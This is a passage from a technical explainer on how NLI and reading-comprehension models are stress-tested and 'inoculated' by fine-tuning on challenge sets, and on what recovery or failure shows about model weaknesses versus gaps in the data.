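| Word overlap | Add "and true is true" to the hypothesis | "The country's history has been turbulent and true is true" |
| Negation | Add "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | "The country's history has been turbulent and false is not true" |
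| Length mismatch | Add "and true is true" to the premise five times | "Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history", then the five additions |
| Spelling errors | Swap two adjacent letters in one hypothesis word, or replace a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard | "I have disobeyed your ordets" |
| Numerical reasoning | Generate hypotheses by rule from solved algebra problems | The premise gives Adam's adolescence as 1/6 of his life, and the hypothesis as less than 1/6 |
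| Antonyms | Replace a word with its opposite | A venture justified itself "by failure" in the premise and "by success" in the hypothesis |

The word overlap test works in the opposite direction from HANS, because the added phrase contains words that the premise usually lacks. A model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment should therefore miss some true entailments.

The negation test was designed to exploit the association between negation and contradiction, but the models' errors were mostly not wrong "contradiction" answers. Naik and colleagues found that models tended to answer "neutral" wrongly. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo, 2020) reports the same pattern for BERT and XLNet, another pre-trained model. Both mainly mistook entailments for neutral pairs, while RoBERTa mainly mistook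 neutral pairs for entailments. A low score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model uses "not" as a clue to contradiction.

Overlap may not fully explain the other test either. Adding "and true is true" to the hypothesis once lowered XLNet's accuracy by about 20 points. Each further copy reduced the overlap more, but accuracy rose each time and almost returned to normal.

### How inoculation works

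The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a model on the original training data, in this case MultiNLI.
2. Measure its accuracy on the original test set and on the challenge set. The difference is the performance gap.
3. Fine-tune the model on challenge samples of increasing size, up to 1,000 examples. Each sample includes all the smaller ones.
4. Stop each run when accuracy on the original development set has not improved for five passes through the sample.
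5. Test each resulting model on the original test set and on challenge examples kept out of fine-tuning.

Liu and colleagues used the original development set in step 4 to avoid using more challenge data to decide when to stop, and to guard against a model completely forgetting its original task.

Let o₀ and c₀ be the accuracy on the original and challenge test sets before inoculation, and o₁ and c₁ the accuracy afterwards. Two numbers summarise the result:

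share of the gap closed = (c₁ − c₀) / (o₀ − c₀)

loss on the original test set = o₀ − o₁

The figures in this table are invented. All three models start with 80% on the original test set and 50% on the challenge set, a gap of 30 points.

| | Challenge accuracy after | Original accuracy after | Share of the gap closed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 77% | 79% | 27/30 = 90% | 1 point |
| Model B | 52% | 80% | 2/30 = 7% | 0 points |
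| Model C | 80% | 68% | 30/30 = 100% | 12 points |

The share of the gap closed has to be calculated from the gap before inoculation. If a fourth model ended with 60% on both test sets, its two scores would be equal, but it would have closed only a third of that gap and lost 20 points on the original task. The share is also unstable when the gap is small. With a gap of 2.5 points, a one-point change shifts the share by 40 percentage points.

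### Three outcomes

Models A, B and C correspond to the three outcomes that Liu and colleagues distinguished.

| Outcome | What happens | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The challenge score rises to about the original level, and the original score holds | The original training data lacked variety |
| 2 | Neither score changes | The model has a fundamental weakness |
| 3 | The original score falls, whether or not the challenge score rises | The two datasets conflict, for example in their label frequencies or artefacts |

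They were more tentative about Outcome 3 than about the others. They also noted that a dataset and a model can both be at fault, and that real results may fall between the three cases. Later accounts are less careful. A survey, *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), presents the method as a way to tell whether a model fails because training examples are missing or because it is inherently incapable. *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (2024) attributes Outcome 3 to overfitting on the challenge examples, which puts the fault in the fine-tuning instead of the data.

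### What happened to ESIM and Decomposable Attention

Liu and colleagues inoculated ESIM and Decomposable Attention, both trained on MultiNLI, against five of the stress tests. On word overlap and negation, both models improved quickly and kept their original accuracy. ESIM closed more than 90% of the gap on both tests with only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the number of pairs in MultiNLI's training data.

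Spelling errors and length mismatch produced Outcome 2. Neither model closed much of the gap, and accuracy on the original data stayed the same. ESIM may have struggled with spelling errors because it treats words as whole units, so a misspelled word is unfamiliar to it. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained a version of ESIM that also processes the letters of each word. It did not adapt either, and they concluded that the weakness goes beyond how ESIM represents words.

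Fine-tuning on numerical reasoning examples closed the whole gap, with 100 examples for ESIM and 750 for Decomposable Attention. Both models lost substantial accuracy on MultiNLI, so this is Outcome 3. The gain also doesn't show that the models learned to reason about numbers, because a few surface rules are enough to label most of that test.

Two reading comprehension models behaved similarly on a challenge set in which each passage ends with a misleading sentence. One of them, BiDAF, closed over 60% of the gap between its original and challenge scores after fine-tuning on 400 challenge examples, but lost about 7% on the original test set.

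Liu and colleagues left out the antonym test because all of its pairs are contradictions. A model can get a perfect score on it by always answering "contradiction", so inoculation reveals very little.

### Does a quick recovery point to the training data?

Outcome 1, in which a model does well on both test sets after fine-tuning, rules out the explanation that the model is incapable of doing so. But a model may close the gap between the two without learning anything general about language. The word overlap and negation tests each add one fixed phrase, which a model can learn to ignore. Liu and colleagues also made their fine-tuning examples from MultiNLI's training pairs, so the models had already trained on everything in them except the added phrase.

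Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) ran a harder test in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. They built sentence pairs that differ in one noun, such as "plants" and "flowers". Children who are holding flowers are holding plants, but "not" reverses the inference, so children who are not holding plants are not holding flowers. A BERT model trained on SNLI correctly labelled 94.4% of the pairs without "not" but 2.2% of the pairs with it, as if the word were absent.

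Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on some of the negated pairs and tested it on others whose substituted nouns had not appeared in the fine-tuning pairs. It scored 90.0%, and its SNLI accuracy fell only from 90.8% to 90.5%. A model could not achieve this result by ignoring a phrase or memorising pairs of nouns.

We cannot tell from Outcome 1 alone what the original data lacked. Only 38 SNLI examples contain negation in both sentences, but adding MultiNLI, which has about 18,000 such pairs, to the training data gave almost the same results. So if the fault lies in the data, the data must lack something more specific than sentences with "not".

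A quick recovery is sometimes taken as a sign that the model already had the skill. In *What Does My QA Model Know?* (2019), RoBERTa's score on a test of word categories rose from 59% to 77% after 100 examples, which the paper describes as strong evidence of "prior competence". Geiger and colleagues ran a useful check on this kind of claim by leaving out earlier stages of training:

| Training before the negated pairs | ESIM | BERT |
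|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and SNLI | 96.2% | 90.0% |
| Pre-training only | 98.0% | 96.7% |
| None | 35.5% | 62.3% |

Both models needed pre-training, which for ESIM means ready-made representations of single words, but neither needed SNLI. So the models already had useful knowledge from pre-training, probably of how word meanings relate. They seem to have used the fine-tuning pairs to learn how "not" reverses an inference.

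### Does a failure to adapt point to the model?

One successful run is enough to show that a model can fit both datasets, but a failed run does not show that it cannot, because a different sample, learning rate or stopping rule might have worked. Liu and colleagues acknowledged part of this when they distinguished inoculation in general from their own way of carrying it out.

The learning rate determines how far each training step moves the weights. Liu and colleagues tried values between 0.000001 and 0.01, so a badly chosen rate probably doesn't explain their results. It could easily mislead an experimenter who tried fewer values. When Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021) inoculated a RoBERTa model in *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, training did not converge at two of the three rates they tried.

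The stopping rule is more of a concern because it depends only on the original development set. If the challenge examples never improve that score, training ends after about six passes, even if the challenge score is still rising. With 100 examples, the model would process roughly 600 sentence pairs in total, counting repeats. The models did adapt to three other tests under the same rule, so it doesn't prevent adaptation in general, but some patterns may take longer to learn than others.

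The sample size also matters, because 100 examples of the negation test repeat the same phrase 100 times, while 100 spelling examples contain many different misspellings. Training on "ordets" doesn't help a model much with the next misspelling. The letter-based ESIM may have needed far more than 1,000 examples, especially since its original training did little to teach it that two spellings can stand for the same word.

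Before inoculation, ESIM's accuracy on the length mismatch challenge set was only 2.5 points lower than on the original test set, so there was little room for improvement. The gap persisted after inoculation, but such a small gap is weak evidence of a fundamental flaw.

A model's failure on a challenge set is stronger evidence of a flaw in the model when its design explains the failure. In *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019) generated eight challenge sets on logic and word meaning. One covers comparisons of height, such as "John is taller than Gordon". The Decomposable Attention model never mastered this set. It ignores word order, so it cannot distinguish that sentence from "Gordon is taller than John", and more examples would not help.

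Richardson and colleagues also trained models on each challenge set from scratch, which is a good control for Outcome 2. If a model can learn the challenge data from scratch but not after training on MultiNLI, it has the capacity to learn that data, so the failure must come from switching from one dataset to the other.

### Does a loss on the original test set point to a conflict?

Outcome 3 depends on the model as well as the two datasets. Geiger and colleagues found that ESIM learned their negated pairs even better than BERT did, but ESIM's SNLI accuracy fell from 87.9% to 56.9%. Under the usual interpretation, the same examples reveal a gap in SNLI when BERT is fine-tuned on them, but a conflict with SNLI when ESIM is.

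ESIM may have lost accuracy on SNLI because it learned to stop answering "contradiction" from the negated pairs, which are all entailments or neutral pairs. About a third of SNLI's test pairs are contradictions. If ESIM got all of these wrong and did as well as before on the others, it would score about 2/3 × 87.9% = 58.6%, close to the actual figure. Geiger and colleagues do not report ESIM's errors by label, so this explanation is a guess.

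In other experiments, fine-tuning on data with missing labels has clearly reduced accuracy on the original task. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, Thorne and Vlachos (2020) fine-tuned ESIM on the antonym test, where every answer is "contradiction". Its accuracy became nearly perfect on that test but fell to just above chance on MultiNLI. They also fine-tuned a BERT fact-checking model on data with only two of the task's three labels, and its accuracy on the original task fell from 87% to 79%.

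The RoBERTa experiment by Gupta, Bhat and colleagues has the same complication. Their premises were Wikipedia tables, and they inoculated the model with edited hypotheses, none of them neutral. After 100 examples, accuracy on the main test set fell from 74.9% to 67.4%. On a subset of original pairs without the neutral label, it fell only from 68.9% to 68.1%, which suggests that the model lost mainly its ability to recognise neutral pairs. But in a second experiment, where they edited the tables instead, accuracy on pairs without the neutral label fell by about 6 points, which the missing label cannot explain.

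The size of a loss also depends on how the experimenter selects and trains the model. Liu and colleagues reported the learning rate that gave the best challenge score. A rate with a slightly lower challenge score might have preserved much more of the original accuracy, and their results would not show it. Richardson and colleagues instead chose the settings with the highest average of the two scores:

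M* = argmax over M of ½ [S_challenge(M) + S_original(M)]

They called this lossless inoculation, although some loss remained. With up to 3,000 examples from each challenge set, BERT averaged about 98% on those sets and lost 1.3 points on MultiNLI. ESIM lost 5.9 points and Decomposable Attention lost 6.7. They warned that even BERT often forgot its original task under less suitable settings.

When fine-tuning, Thorne and Vlachos penalised changes to the weights that matter most for the original task. After ESIM was fine-tuned on numerical reasoning examples, its MultiNLI accuracy fell from 77.9% to 75.4% without the penalty, but only to 76.8% with it. The penalty therefore prevented more than half of the loss without changing either dataset.

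### What changed with later models

ESIM and Decomposable Attention are older than BERT, and pre-trained models lose much less performance on the original test set after inoculation. The next table compares this loss in three studies. The figures for *What Does My QA Model Know?* are approximate and come from a test of synonyms in question answering.

| Study | Loss for ESIM | Loss for BERT |
|---|---|---|
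| Geiger and colleagues | 31.0 points | 0.3 points |
| Richardson and colleagues | 5.9 points | 1.3 points |
| *What Does My QA Model Know?* | 7 points | 1 point |

Later models also offer an independent check on the first two outcomes. A better model trained on the same NLI data should handle spelling errors if they expose a weakness of the model, but it should still fail the word overlap and negation tests if those expose a gap in the data. Aspillaga and colleagues trained several models on MultiNLI without inoculating them. The table shows the models' performance gaps in percentage points, calculated from the reported accuracies. The BiLSTMs are older networks that process words in sequence.

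| Model | Word overlap | Negation | Length mismatch | Spelling errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic BiLSTM | 13.2 | 18.8 | 20.5 | 5.2 |
| Stacked BiLSTM | 27.0 | 34.7 | 26.0 | 23.1 |
| BERT | 24.8 | 28.7 | 2.3 | 6.5 |
| XLNet | 18.2 | 29.2 | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| RoBERTa | 25.7 | 31.0 | 2.5 | 4.7 |

The gaps for word overlap and negation remained large, which supports the view that MultiNLI leaves something out. The evidence from the spelling and length mismatch tests is mixed. Those gaps were far smaller than the stacked BiLSTM's, but the basic BiLSTM already had a small gap for spelling, and ESIM already had a small gap for length mismatch.

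Pre-training also makes it harder to distinguish a model's weakness from a gap in its data. BERT has a different design from ESIM, but it was also pre-trained on billions of words that were not used to train ESIM. If BERT handles misspellings, either difference could be the reason. "Model weakness" in Outcome 2 can therefore mean a shortage of pre-training data.

Larger models narrowed the remaining gaps but did not close them. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models with up to 13 billion weights. The best results on each stress test ranged from 76.8% (a gap of 14.4 points) to 90.6% (a gap of 0.9 points). The models nearly solved the spelling and length tests but still had difficulty with negation.

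For prompted LLMs, the nearest equivalent to inoculation is adding solved examples from the challenge set to the prompt. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues instead added three ordinary MultiNLI pairs, and accuracy on their version of the negation test rose by about 10 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo but fell by about 5 for GPT-4.

LLMs can also fail a challenge set because they give almost the same answer every time, a problem that hardly arose with ESIM. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) tested several small open models on 42,000 prompts about negation, without solved examples. Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 Mini and Gemma 3 did the task reliably, but Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 chose the same one of the three possible answers for nearly every prompt. If a model like that improved sharply after fine-tuning on 100 challenge examples, it might have learned only when to use the other two answers. An experimenter could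 check by first fine-tuning it on 100 ordinary NLI pairs and measuring how much of the performance gap remains.

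## How can a challenge score rise when the phenomenon has not been learned?

The challenge examples used for inoculation and for testing usually come from the same program or procedure, so a model can raise its score by learning any regularity that runs through the whole collection, even one unrelated to the phenomenon the examples were designed to test. These regularities can be stronger than the ones crowd workers introduce, because a program follows its rules without exception.

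### Three rules for the number test

The numerical reasoning stress test has 7,596 pairs, with equal numbers of each label. ESIM closed its whole performance gap on this test after 100 examples. Liu and colleagues doubted that a model could learn to reason about numbers from so few examples and looked for an easier explanation. They found three rules that, applied in order, label 82% of the pairs correctly:

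| Rule | Pairs it covers | Pairs it gets right |
|---|---|---|
| If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction" | 1,235 | 1,235 |
| If the hypothesis contains one of these phrases, answer "neutral" | 2,664 | 2,532 |
| If only the premise contains one, answer "entailment" | 3,697 | 2,466 |
| Total | 7,596 | 6,233 |

The rule for "neutral" is right 95% of the time. None of the rules compares two numbers.

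They work because of how the program wrote the pairs. To make an entailment, it changed a number and put "more than" or "less than" in front of it. To make a neutral pair, it swapped the two sentences of an entailment. To make a contradiction, it either changed the number without adding a phrase or added a phrase without changing the number. By Naik and colleagues' description, the phrase should appear in the hypotheses of entailments and the premises of neutral pairs, but Liu and colleagues counted the reverse. One account seems to have swapped the premise and hypothesis, but in both, the position of the phrase predicts the label.

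The procedure also suggests a fourth rule, which is to answer "contradiction" when both sentences contain the same number. Most of the remaining errors are 1,231 contradictions that the last rule labels as entailments, and the sentences in these pairs should have matching numbers. A model that also followed the fourth rule would get about 98% of the test right without being able to tell which of two numbers is larger.

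### A single label

A model can pass the antonym test by always answering "contradiction", because every pair has that label. A perfect score would be suspicious. Naik and colleagues had three annotators check 100 of the pairs, and at least two of them called the pair a contradiction in only 86 cases. Replacing a word with its opposite doesn't always produce a contradiction, for example when the sentence says only that something can happen. A model that judged each pair on its merits would probably score lower than one that always gave the same answer.

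### A fixed position

Adversarial SQuAD, the reading comprehension challenge set that Liu and colleagues also used, ends each passage with a distractor sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. For a question about which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, the distractor is "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV". A model can answer correctly by distinguishing the two events. It can also learn to ignore the last sentence, or to reject Jeff Dean, who is the false answer whenever the question asks for a person.

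Jia and Liang (2017) checked for this in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, which introduced the challenge. They retrained the BiDAF model on both ordinary examples and examples with distractors. This raised its F1 score on the challenge, which measures how well the words of its answers match those of the correct ones, from 34.8 to 70.4. They then moved the distractor to the beginning of the passage and replaced the false answers, for example changing Jeff Dean to Charles Babbage. On this version, the retrained model scored only 39.2, compared with 34.3 for the original model.

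*Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (Wang and Bansal, 2018) separated the two changes using a stronger model. The table shows the model's F1 scores after three kinds of training.

| Training data | No distractor | Distractor last | Distractor first | Distractor first, new false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 42.0 |
| With distractors, always last | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 46.9 |
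| With distractors in random places and varied false answers | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 77.1 |

For the model trained with distractors at the end, moving them to the front lowered the score by about 28 points, and changing the false answers lowered it by another 5, so position was the more important cue. A model trained with distractors always at the front scored 79.8 when they came first and 60.2 when they came last.

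The bottom row of the table is more encouraging, because the model still gained about 35 points when it could not rely on a fixed position or a fixed set of false answers. It must have learned some other way to recognise distractors, but the same rules generated the training and test sentences, so this method may also be specific to those rules.

The same question arises for *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, whose attack adds one word to the start of the hypothesis. An automated search selected words that push a model towards a wrong label, such as "nobody" for entailments and "cats" for neutral pairs. Adding these words reduced ELECTRA-Small's accuracy on entailments from 90% to 26%, and fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, half of them with such words, restored it to 90%.

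After fine-tuning, the study tested the model only on ordinary SNLI examples and on its own attack. It did not repeat an earlier test that put randomly chosen words in front of the hypotheses, on which the model's accuracy on entailments was 71% before fine-tuning. The recovery could therefore mean that the model learned to ignore the first word of a hypothesis, or only to ignore the particular words used in the attack. Neither would show that it had stopped using "nobody" as a clue elsewhere in a sentence.

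### Changing one thing between training and testing

Liu and colleagues found some of these shortcuts by inspecting the data. In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) proposed a more systematic method. They built challenge sets in which they could vary one property, such as sentence structure or the range of numbers, between the fine-tuning and test examples. If a model has learned the phenomenon itself, changing that property should make little difference to its score.

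The study examined the dative alternation, in which "baked him a cake" means the same as "baked a cake for him", and simple reasoning with "more than" and "less than".

The researchers started with real premises from MultiNLI, such as "Even our noble Saudi allies aren't willing to lend us their air bases". They turned each premise into a template by replacing at least four parts with slots and keeping the words that matter for the phenomenon, here "lend". Crowd workers filled one slot at a time, leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged, with phrases at most one word longer or shorter than the original. The researchers checked six phrases for each slot and combined them into hundreds of new premises, such as "The allies across the sea have promised to lend Italy some of their land".

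A program then generated the hypotheses:

| Phenomenon | Premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dative | "… lend Italy some of their land" | "… lend some of their land to Italy" or "… lend some of their land" | – | "… lend Italy" |
| Numbers | "… lasted more than 7 years" | "… lasted more than 2 years" | "… lasted 8 years" | "… lasted less than 5 years" |

The final collection contained about 91,000 dative pairs from 28 templates and 602,000 number pairs from 30 templates. Rozen and colleagues classified the templates as simple, medium or complex. Simple templates had fewer than 16 words, while complex ones had more than 25, with the dative verb or the number deeper in the sentence's grammatical structure.

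### New verbs but not new structures

A BERT model trained on MultiNLI initially labelled nearly all the dative entailments correctly but only 2% of the contradictions. The model behaves similarly on HANS, probably for the same reason, since the dative hypotheses consist almost entirely of words from the premise.

Rozen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on up to 4,000 dative pairs and tested it on pairs from other templates. Its accuracy on contradictions rose to about 90%, while its accuracy on MultiNLI fell by about 2 points. The usual interpretation of inoculation would be that MultiNLI had simply lacked examples of the dative alternation.

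The researchers fine-tuned the model on pairs from five templates and tested it on the same templates with different phrases in the slots. The model did about equally well whether the test sentences kept the original verb or used one absent from the fine-tuning data.

Changing the sentence structure made a larger difference. The model did well on simple test sentences whichever level of complexity it had trained on, but it did worse on complex sentences after training on simple ones than after training on complex ones. Rozen and colleagues concluded that the model had not learned the alternation independently of where the phrases appear in the sentence.

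A model could produce the same pattern with a rule about missing words. Both kinds of entailed hypothesis mention the thing lent, while the contradictory one leaves it out. In the example above, the thing lent is also the last phrase of the premise, so a model could answer "contradiction" whenever the premise's last words are missing from the hypothesis. This rule would fail if the premise continued after that phrase. This is a conjecture, but it shows why a test with new verbs is not enough, because the rule works for any verb.

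### Numbers outside the training range

BERT needed much more training on the number test. It began at about 40% accuracy and did well only after about 10,000 examples. After 100,000, it was nearly perfect on templates it had not seen, although its MultiNLI accuracy fell by up to 6.5 points. Rozen and colleagues again noted that, under the usual interpretation of such results, the problem lay in MultiNLI, not the model.

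Training and test sentences came from different templates, but their numbers came from the same range, 2 to 999. For a stricter test, the researchers fine-tuned the model only on numbers from 30 to 49, then tested it on new sentences with numbers from 30 to 49, 60 to 79 or 200 to 299. They used the same templates throughout so that structure could not affect the result.

The model did much better on the familiar range of numbers. On the others, it remained below 70% even after 20,000 examples and seemed to have stopped improving. Numbers from 1,000 to 9,999 gave similar results to those from 200 to 299. Changing sentence complexity mattered far less, making a difference of at most 3.2 points after 3,000 examples.

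This result contradicts the earlier explanation that MultiNLI merely lacked examples. If that were so, a model that had learned to compare numbers from the new examples should also have been able to compare 210 with 250. Rozen and colleagues therefore concluded that the model itself has a weakness that their ordinary test had hidden.

Even the score of nearly 70% may overstate the model's ability to reason about unfamiliar numbers. The next table shows the correct label when the number b in the hypothesis is smaller or larger than the number a in the premise.

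| Premise | Hypothesis "b" | Hypothesis "more than b" | Hypothesis "less than b" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" | Contradiction either way | Smaller: entailment. Larger: contradiction | Smaller: contradiction. Larger: entailment |
| "more than a" | Smaller: contradiction. Larger: neutral | Smaller: entailment. Larger: neutral | Smaller: contradiction. Larger: neutral |
| "less than a" | Smaller: neutral. Larger: contradiction | Smaller: neutral. Larger: entailment |

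Suppose a model has learned which labels each combination of phrases allows, but not how to tell which number is larger. One of the nine combinations allows only one label, so the model always gets it right, and it can guess between two labels for the other eight. If all these cases were equally common, it would be right (1 + 8 × ½)/9 = 56% of the time. If the three labels were equally common instead, the best guesses would give about 64%. A score just under 70% is not far above that.

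Rozen and colleagues suspected that the model had memorised pairs of numbers. This is plausible for the narrow range, 30 to 49, which has only 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs of different numbers. With 20,000 examples, the model would see each pair about 50 times. But there are nearly a million such pairs between 2 and 999, and 100,000 examples can include at most about a tenth of them. To be nearly perfect on the wider range, the model must have learned something more general, perhaps roughly where each number ranks. That would still not help with numbers absent from the training data.

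*Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (2019) reports a similar limit outside NLI. Models trained to add integers from one range struggled with numbers outside it.

Whether or not the range test is fair, it shows that the high score on familiar numbers was not evidence of a general ability to compare them. In *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) argue that a test is fair only if the training data are sufficient for the generalisation it requires. Standard neural models failed even on artificial datasets that met their formal definition of fairness. It is less clear whether the range test is fair. Nothing in the fine-tuning data shows how 210 relates to 250, and although BERT's pre-training data included many numbers, the model may not have learned their order well enough to use it.

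### Do models ever learn something more general?

The best evidence that models do learn the phenomenon comes from Geiger and colleagues' work on negation. BERT's gain from fine-tuning carried over to nouns that had not appeared in the fine-tuning pairs. The sentences came from SNLI rather than a few templates, so they also varied in structure.

Two details weaken this evidence. The held-out part contains only 200 pairs, and in 152 of them the more specific noun is a kind of dog or building, so the test covers a narrow range of meanings. Also, every pair used for fine-tuning and testing contains "not", so a model could answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis has the more specific noun, without connecting that rule to negation.

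Some of the models may have done this. A simple model that adds up word representations and ignores word order scored 95.5% on the held-out nouns, compared with BERT's 90.0%, but its SNLI accuracy fell from 78.9% to 65.9%. BERT's SNLI accuracy barely changed, which suggests that it reversed the inference only where "not" required it. Retesting BERT on the matching pairs without "not" would have tested this more directly.

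A harder test would include sentences in which the negation doesn't affect the substituted noun. *ScoNe* (2023) adds such sentences to the data, with up to two negations in a sentence, so a model has to determine which of them apply. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* lists *ScoNe* among several tests on which NLI models often fail to generalise across such differences.

### Looking inside the model

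Geiger and colleagues considered a high score on held-out words weak evidence, because many internal procedures could produce it. They wanted to know whether BERT first determined which noun was more general and then reversed the result if the sentence contained "not".

The first step was to train small classifiers to identify the relation between the nouns from BERT's internal vectors. The classifiers succeeded at almost every location examined, which showed that the information was present but not that BERT used it.

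They then swapped vectors between examples. Suppose BERT is given a negated pair in which "trees" becomes "elms", so the correct answer is "entailment". The researchers replace the vector for "elms" with the one for "dogs" from a pair in which "pugs" becomes "dogs". If the vector represents the relation between the nouns, the swap should reverse that relation and change BERT's answer from "entailment" to "neutral". Swapping vectors between two pairs with the same relation should not change the answer.

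The researchers made about 7 million swaps at the most promising of 36 locations, one for every combination of two examples. They then searched for groups of examples within which every swap had the predicted effect. The four largest groups they reported contained 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, or 245 of the 2,678 in the dataset.

Groups this large would be extremely unlikely if each swap had a random effect. But random effects are a weak baseline, because similar sentences tend to have similar vectors and may respond to swaps in similar ways. The largest group covered only 13 of the 69 specific nouns in the data. The procedure seems to describe BERT's behaviour for some families of words, and Geiger and colleagues claim only that BERT implements it partially. They fully searched only one location, so they could have missed larger groups.

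### Logic puzzles with new names

BERT's gains on the eight challenge sets by Richardson and colleagues also held when the words changed. Six of the sets test logic with sentences about people's travels or heights, and the other two test word meaning. The test examples in the six logic sets used entirely different people and places from the fine-tuning data, so the model could not rely on remembered names. On the two word-meaning sets, BERT still did well when the researchers replaced all the nouns and verbs.

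Clues in a single sentence cannot explain these scores either. A hypothesis-only classifier averaged 49% on the six sets about logic and 57% on the other two. Both averages are well above the 34% from always choosing the most common label, so the sets do contain such clues, but both are far below BERT's average of about 98%.

However, the sentence patterns remained the same. In one pattern, the premise is that Dave has visited only Israel, and the hypothesis is that he didn't visit Russia. A model can label such pairs by checking whether the names match, without any wider understanding of "only".

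Another result from Richardson and colleagues suggests that a model can master a challenge set and still do poorly on other tests. When they trained models on individual challenge sets without first training them on SNLI or MultiNLI, the models mastered nearly all of the sets but did worse than chance on standard NLI tests. The models also did badly on expert-written examples covering many of the same logical phenomena. The researchers left open how far such models can generalise.

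### Familiar words in unfamiliar structures

Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Do Neural Models Learn Systematicity of Monotonicity Inference in Natural Language?* with a larger version of the problem that Geiger and colleagues had studied. "Some puppies ran" entails "Some dogs ran", because replacing a noun with a more general one after "some" preserves truth. After "no", a more specific phrase preserves truth instead, so "No dogs ran" entails "No small dogs ran".

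One study generated sentences using eight quantifiers, four that work like "some" and four that work like "no", and seven ways of making a phrase more specific, such as adding an adjective. During training, the models saw every quantifier and every kind of change, but only some combinations of the two. The test used the remaining combinations and had two equally common labels, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

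BERT scored around 75% with the smallest training set and 100% once the set also included all the changes for one more quantifier of each type. This is real generalisation, because the model applied what it had learned to new combinations.

It depended heavily on sentence structure, though. Putting an adverb at the front, as in "Slowly, several small dogs ran", significantly reduced accuracy for BERT and the two older kinds of network in the study, even though the adverb doesn't affect the answer.

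The researchers also varied how deeply clauses were nested. A sentence with no embedded clause has depth 1, "Some animals which chased some dogs ran" has depth 2, and so on. The table shows BERT's accuracy.

| Depths in training | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 75.2% | 55.0% | 49.9% |
| 1 to 3 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 77.9% | 53.5% |
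| 3 only | 49.6% | 49.8% | 100.0% | – | – |
| 4 only | 50.3% | 49.6% | 50.2% | 100.0% | – |
| 5 only | 49.9% | 49.1% | 50.6% | 50.9% | 100.0% |

BERT partly coped with sentences one level deeper than those in training, but dropped to about chance on sentences two levels deeper. Losing track of long sentences probably doesn't fully explain this drop, because the lower rows show that a model trained only on depth 3 was perfect at that depth but could only guess at depth 1, where the sentences are much shorter and require just one of the same steps. This failure is more severe than the one Rozen and colleagues saw with the dative alternation, where models trained on complex sentences still did well on simple ones.

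Adding MultiNLI to the training data did not help BERT handle greater depth. After training on depths 1 and 2, BERT scored 67.8% at depth 3 with MultiNLI and 75.2% without it, although both figures varied by 10 points or more between runs. Yanaka and colleagues found that the added data tended to affect entailments whose hypothesis contains a phrase missing from the premise, such as the entailment from "No dogs ran" to "No small dogs ran". A model relying on lexical overlap would miss these entailments.

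## Do the gains carry over to other constructions and datasets?

In the experiments on nested clauses, BERT's training and test sentences used the same vocabulary and the same few constructions. A gain is more useful if it carries over to constructions missing from the added examples, or to datasets that other people built. Most tests of this use augmentation, which mixes the challenge examples into the original training data and trains the model once. Inoculation fine-tunes the model on the challenge examples after the original training, so the model has more opportunity to forget its original task.

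### Leaving out some of the HANS templates

McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples from the 30 HANS templates to MultiNLI, which made the training data about 8% larger. BERT and ESIM then scored at least 99% on every part of HANS, although none of the test examples had been in the training data. Decomposable Attention, which ignores word order, correctly classified only 26% of the non-entailments that rearrange the premise's words.

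The researchers ran five experiments to check whether BERT and ESIM had simply memorised the 30 templates. Each experiment left six templates out of the added data and tested the models on those six. The table shows BERT's average accuracy, calculated from the published results for each template.

| | MultiNLI only | MultiNLI and the other HANS templates | MultiNLI and all HANS templates |
|---|---|---|---|
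| Entailments | 97% | 73% | 100% |
| Non-entailments | 12% | 56% | 100% |
| Both | 55% | 64% | 100% |

BERT no longer predicted "entailment" by default, but it mislabeled many true entailments. Overall accuracy rose by only 9 points on templates absent from the training data, compared with 45 points on templates included in it.

The average hides large differences. For six constructions, the researchers left out both the entailed and the non-entailed version in the same experiment:

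| Construction | Entailed example | Non-entailed example | Accuracy, entailed | Accuracy, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverb at the start | "Certainly the lawyers advised the manager" / "The lawyers advised the manager" | "Probably the artists saw the authors" / "The artists saw the authors" | 96% | 84% |
| Prepositional phrase | "The tourists by the actor called the authors" / "The tourists called the authors" | "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" / "The doctors saw the manager" | 100% | 97% |
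| Relative clause | "The actors that danced encouraged the author" / "The actors encouraged the author" | "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" / "The banker called the tourists" | 100% | 84% |
| Clause after "because", "unless" etc. | "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" / "The banker ran" | "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" / "The senators ran" | 3% | 100% |
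| Main clause next to such a clause | "Although the secretaries slept, the judges danced" / "The judges danced" | "Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned" / "The doctors resigned" | 97% | 17% |
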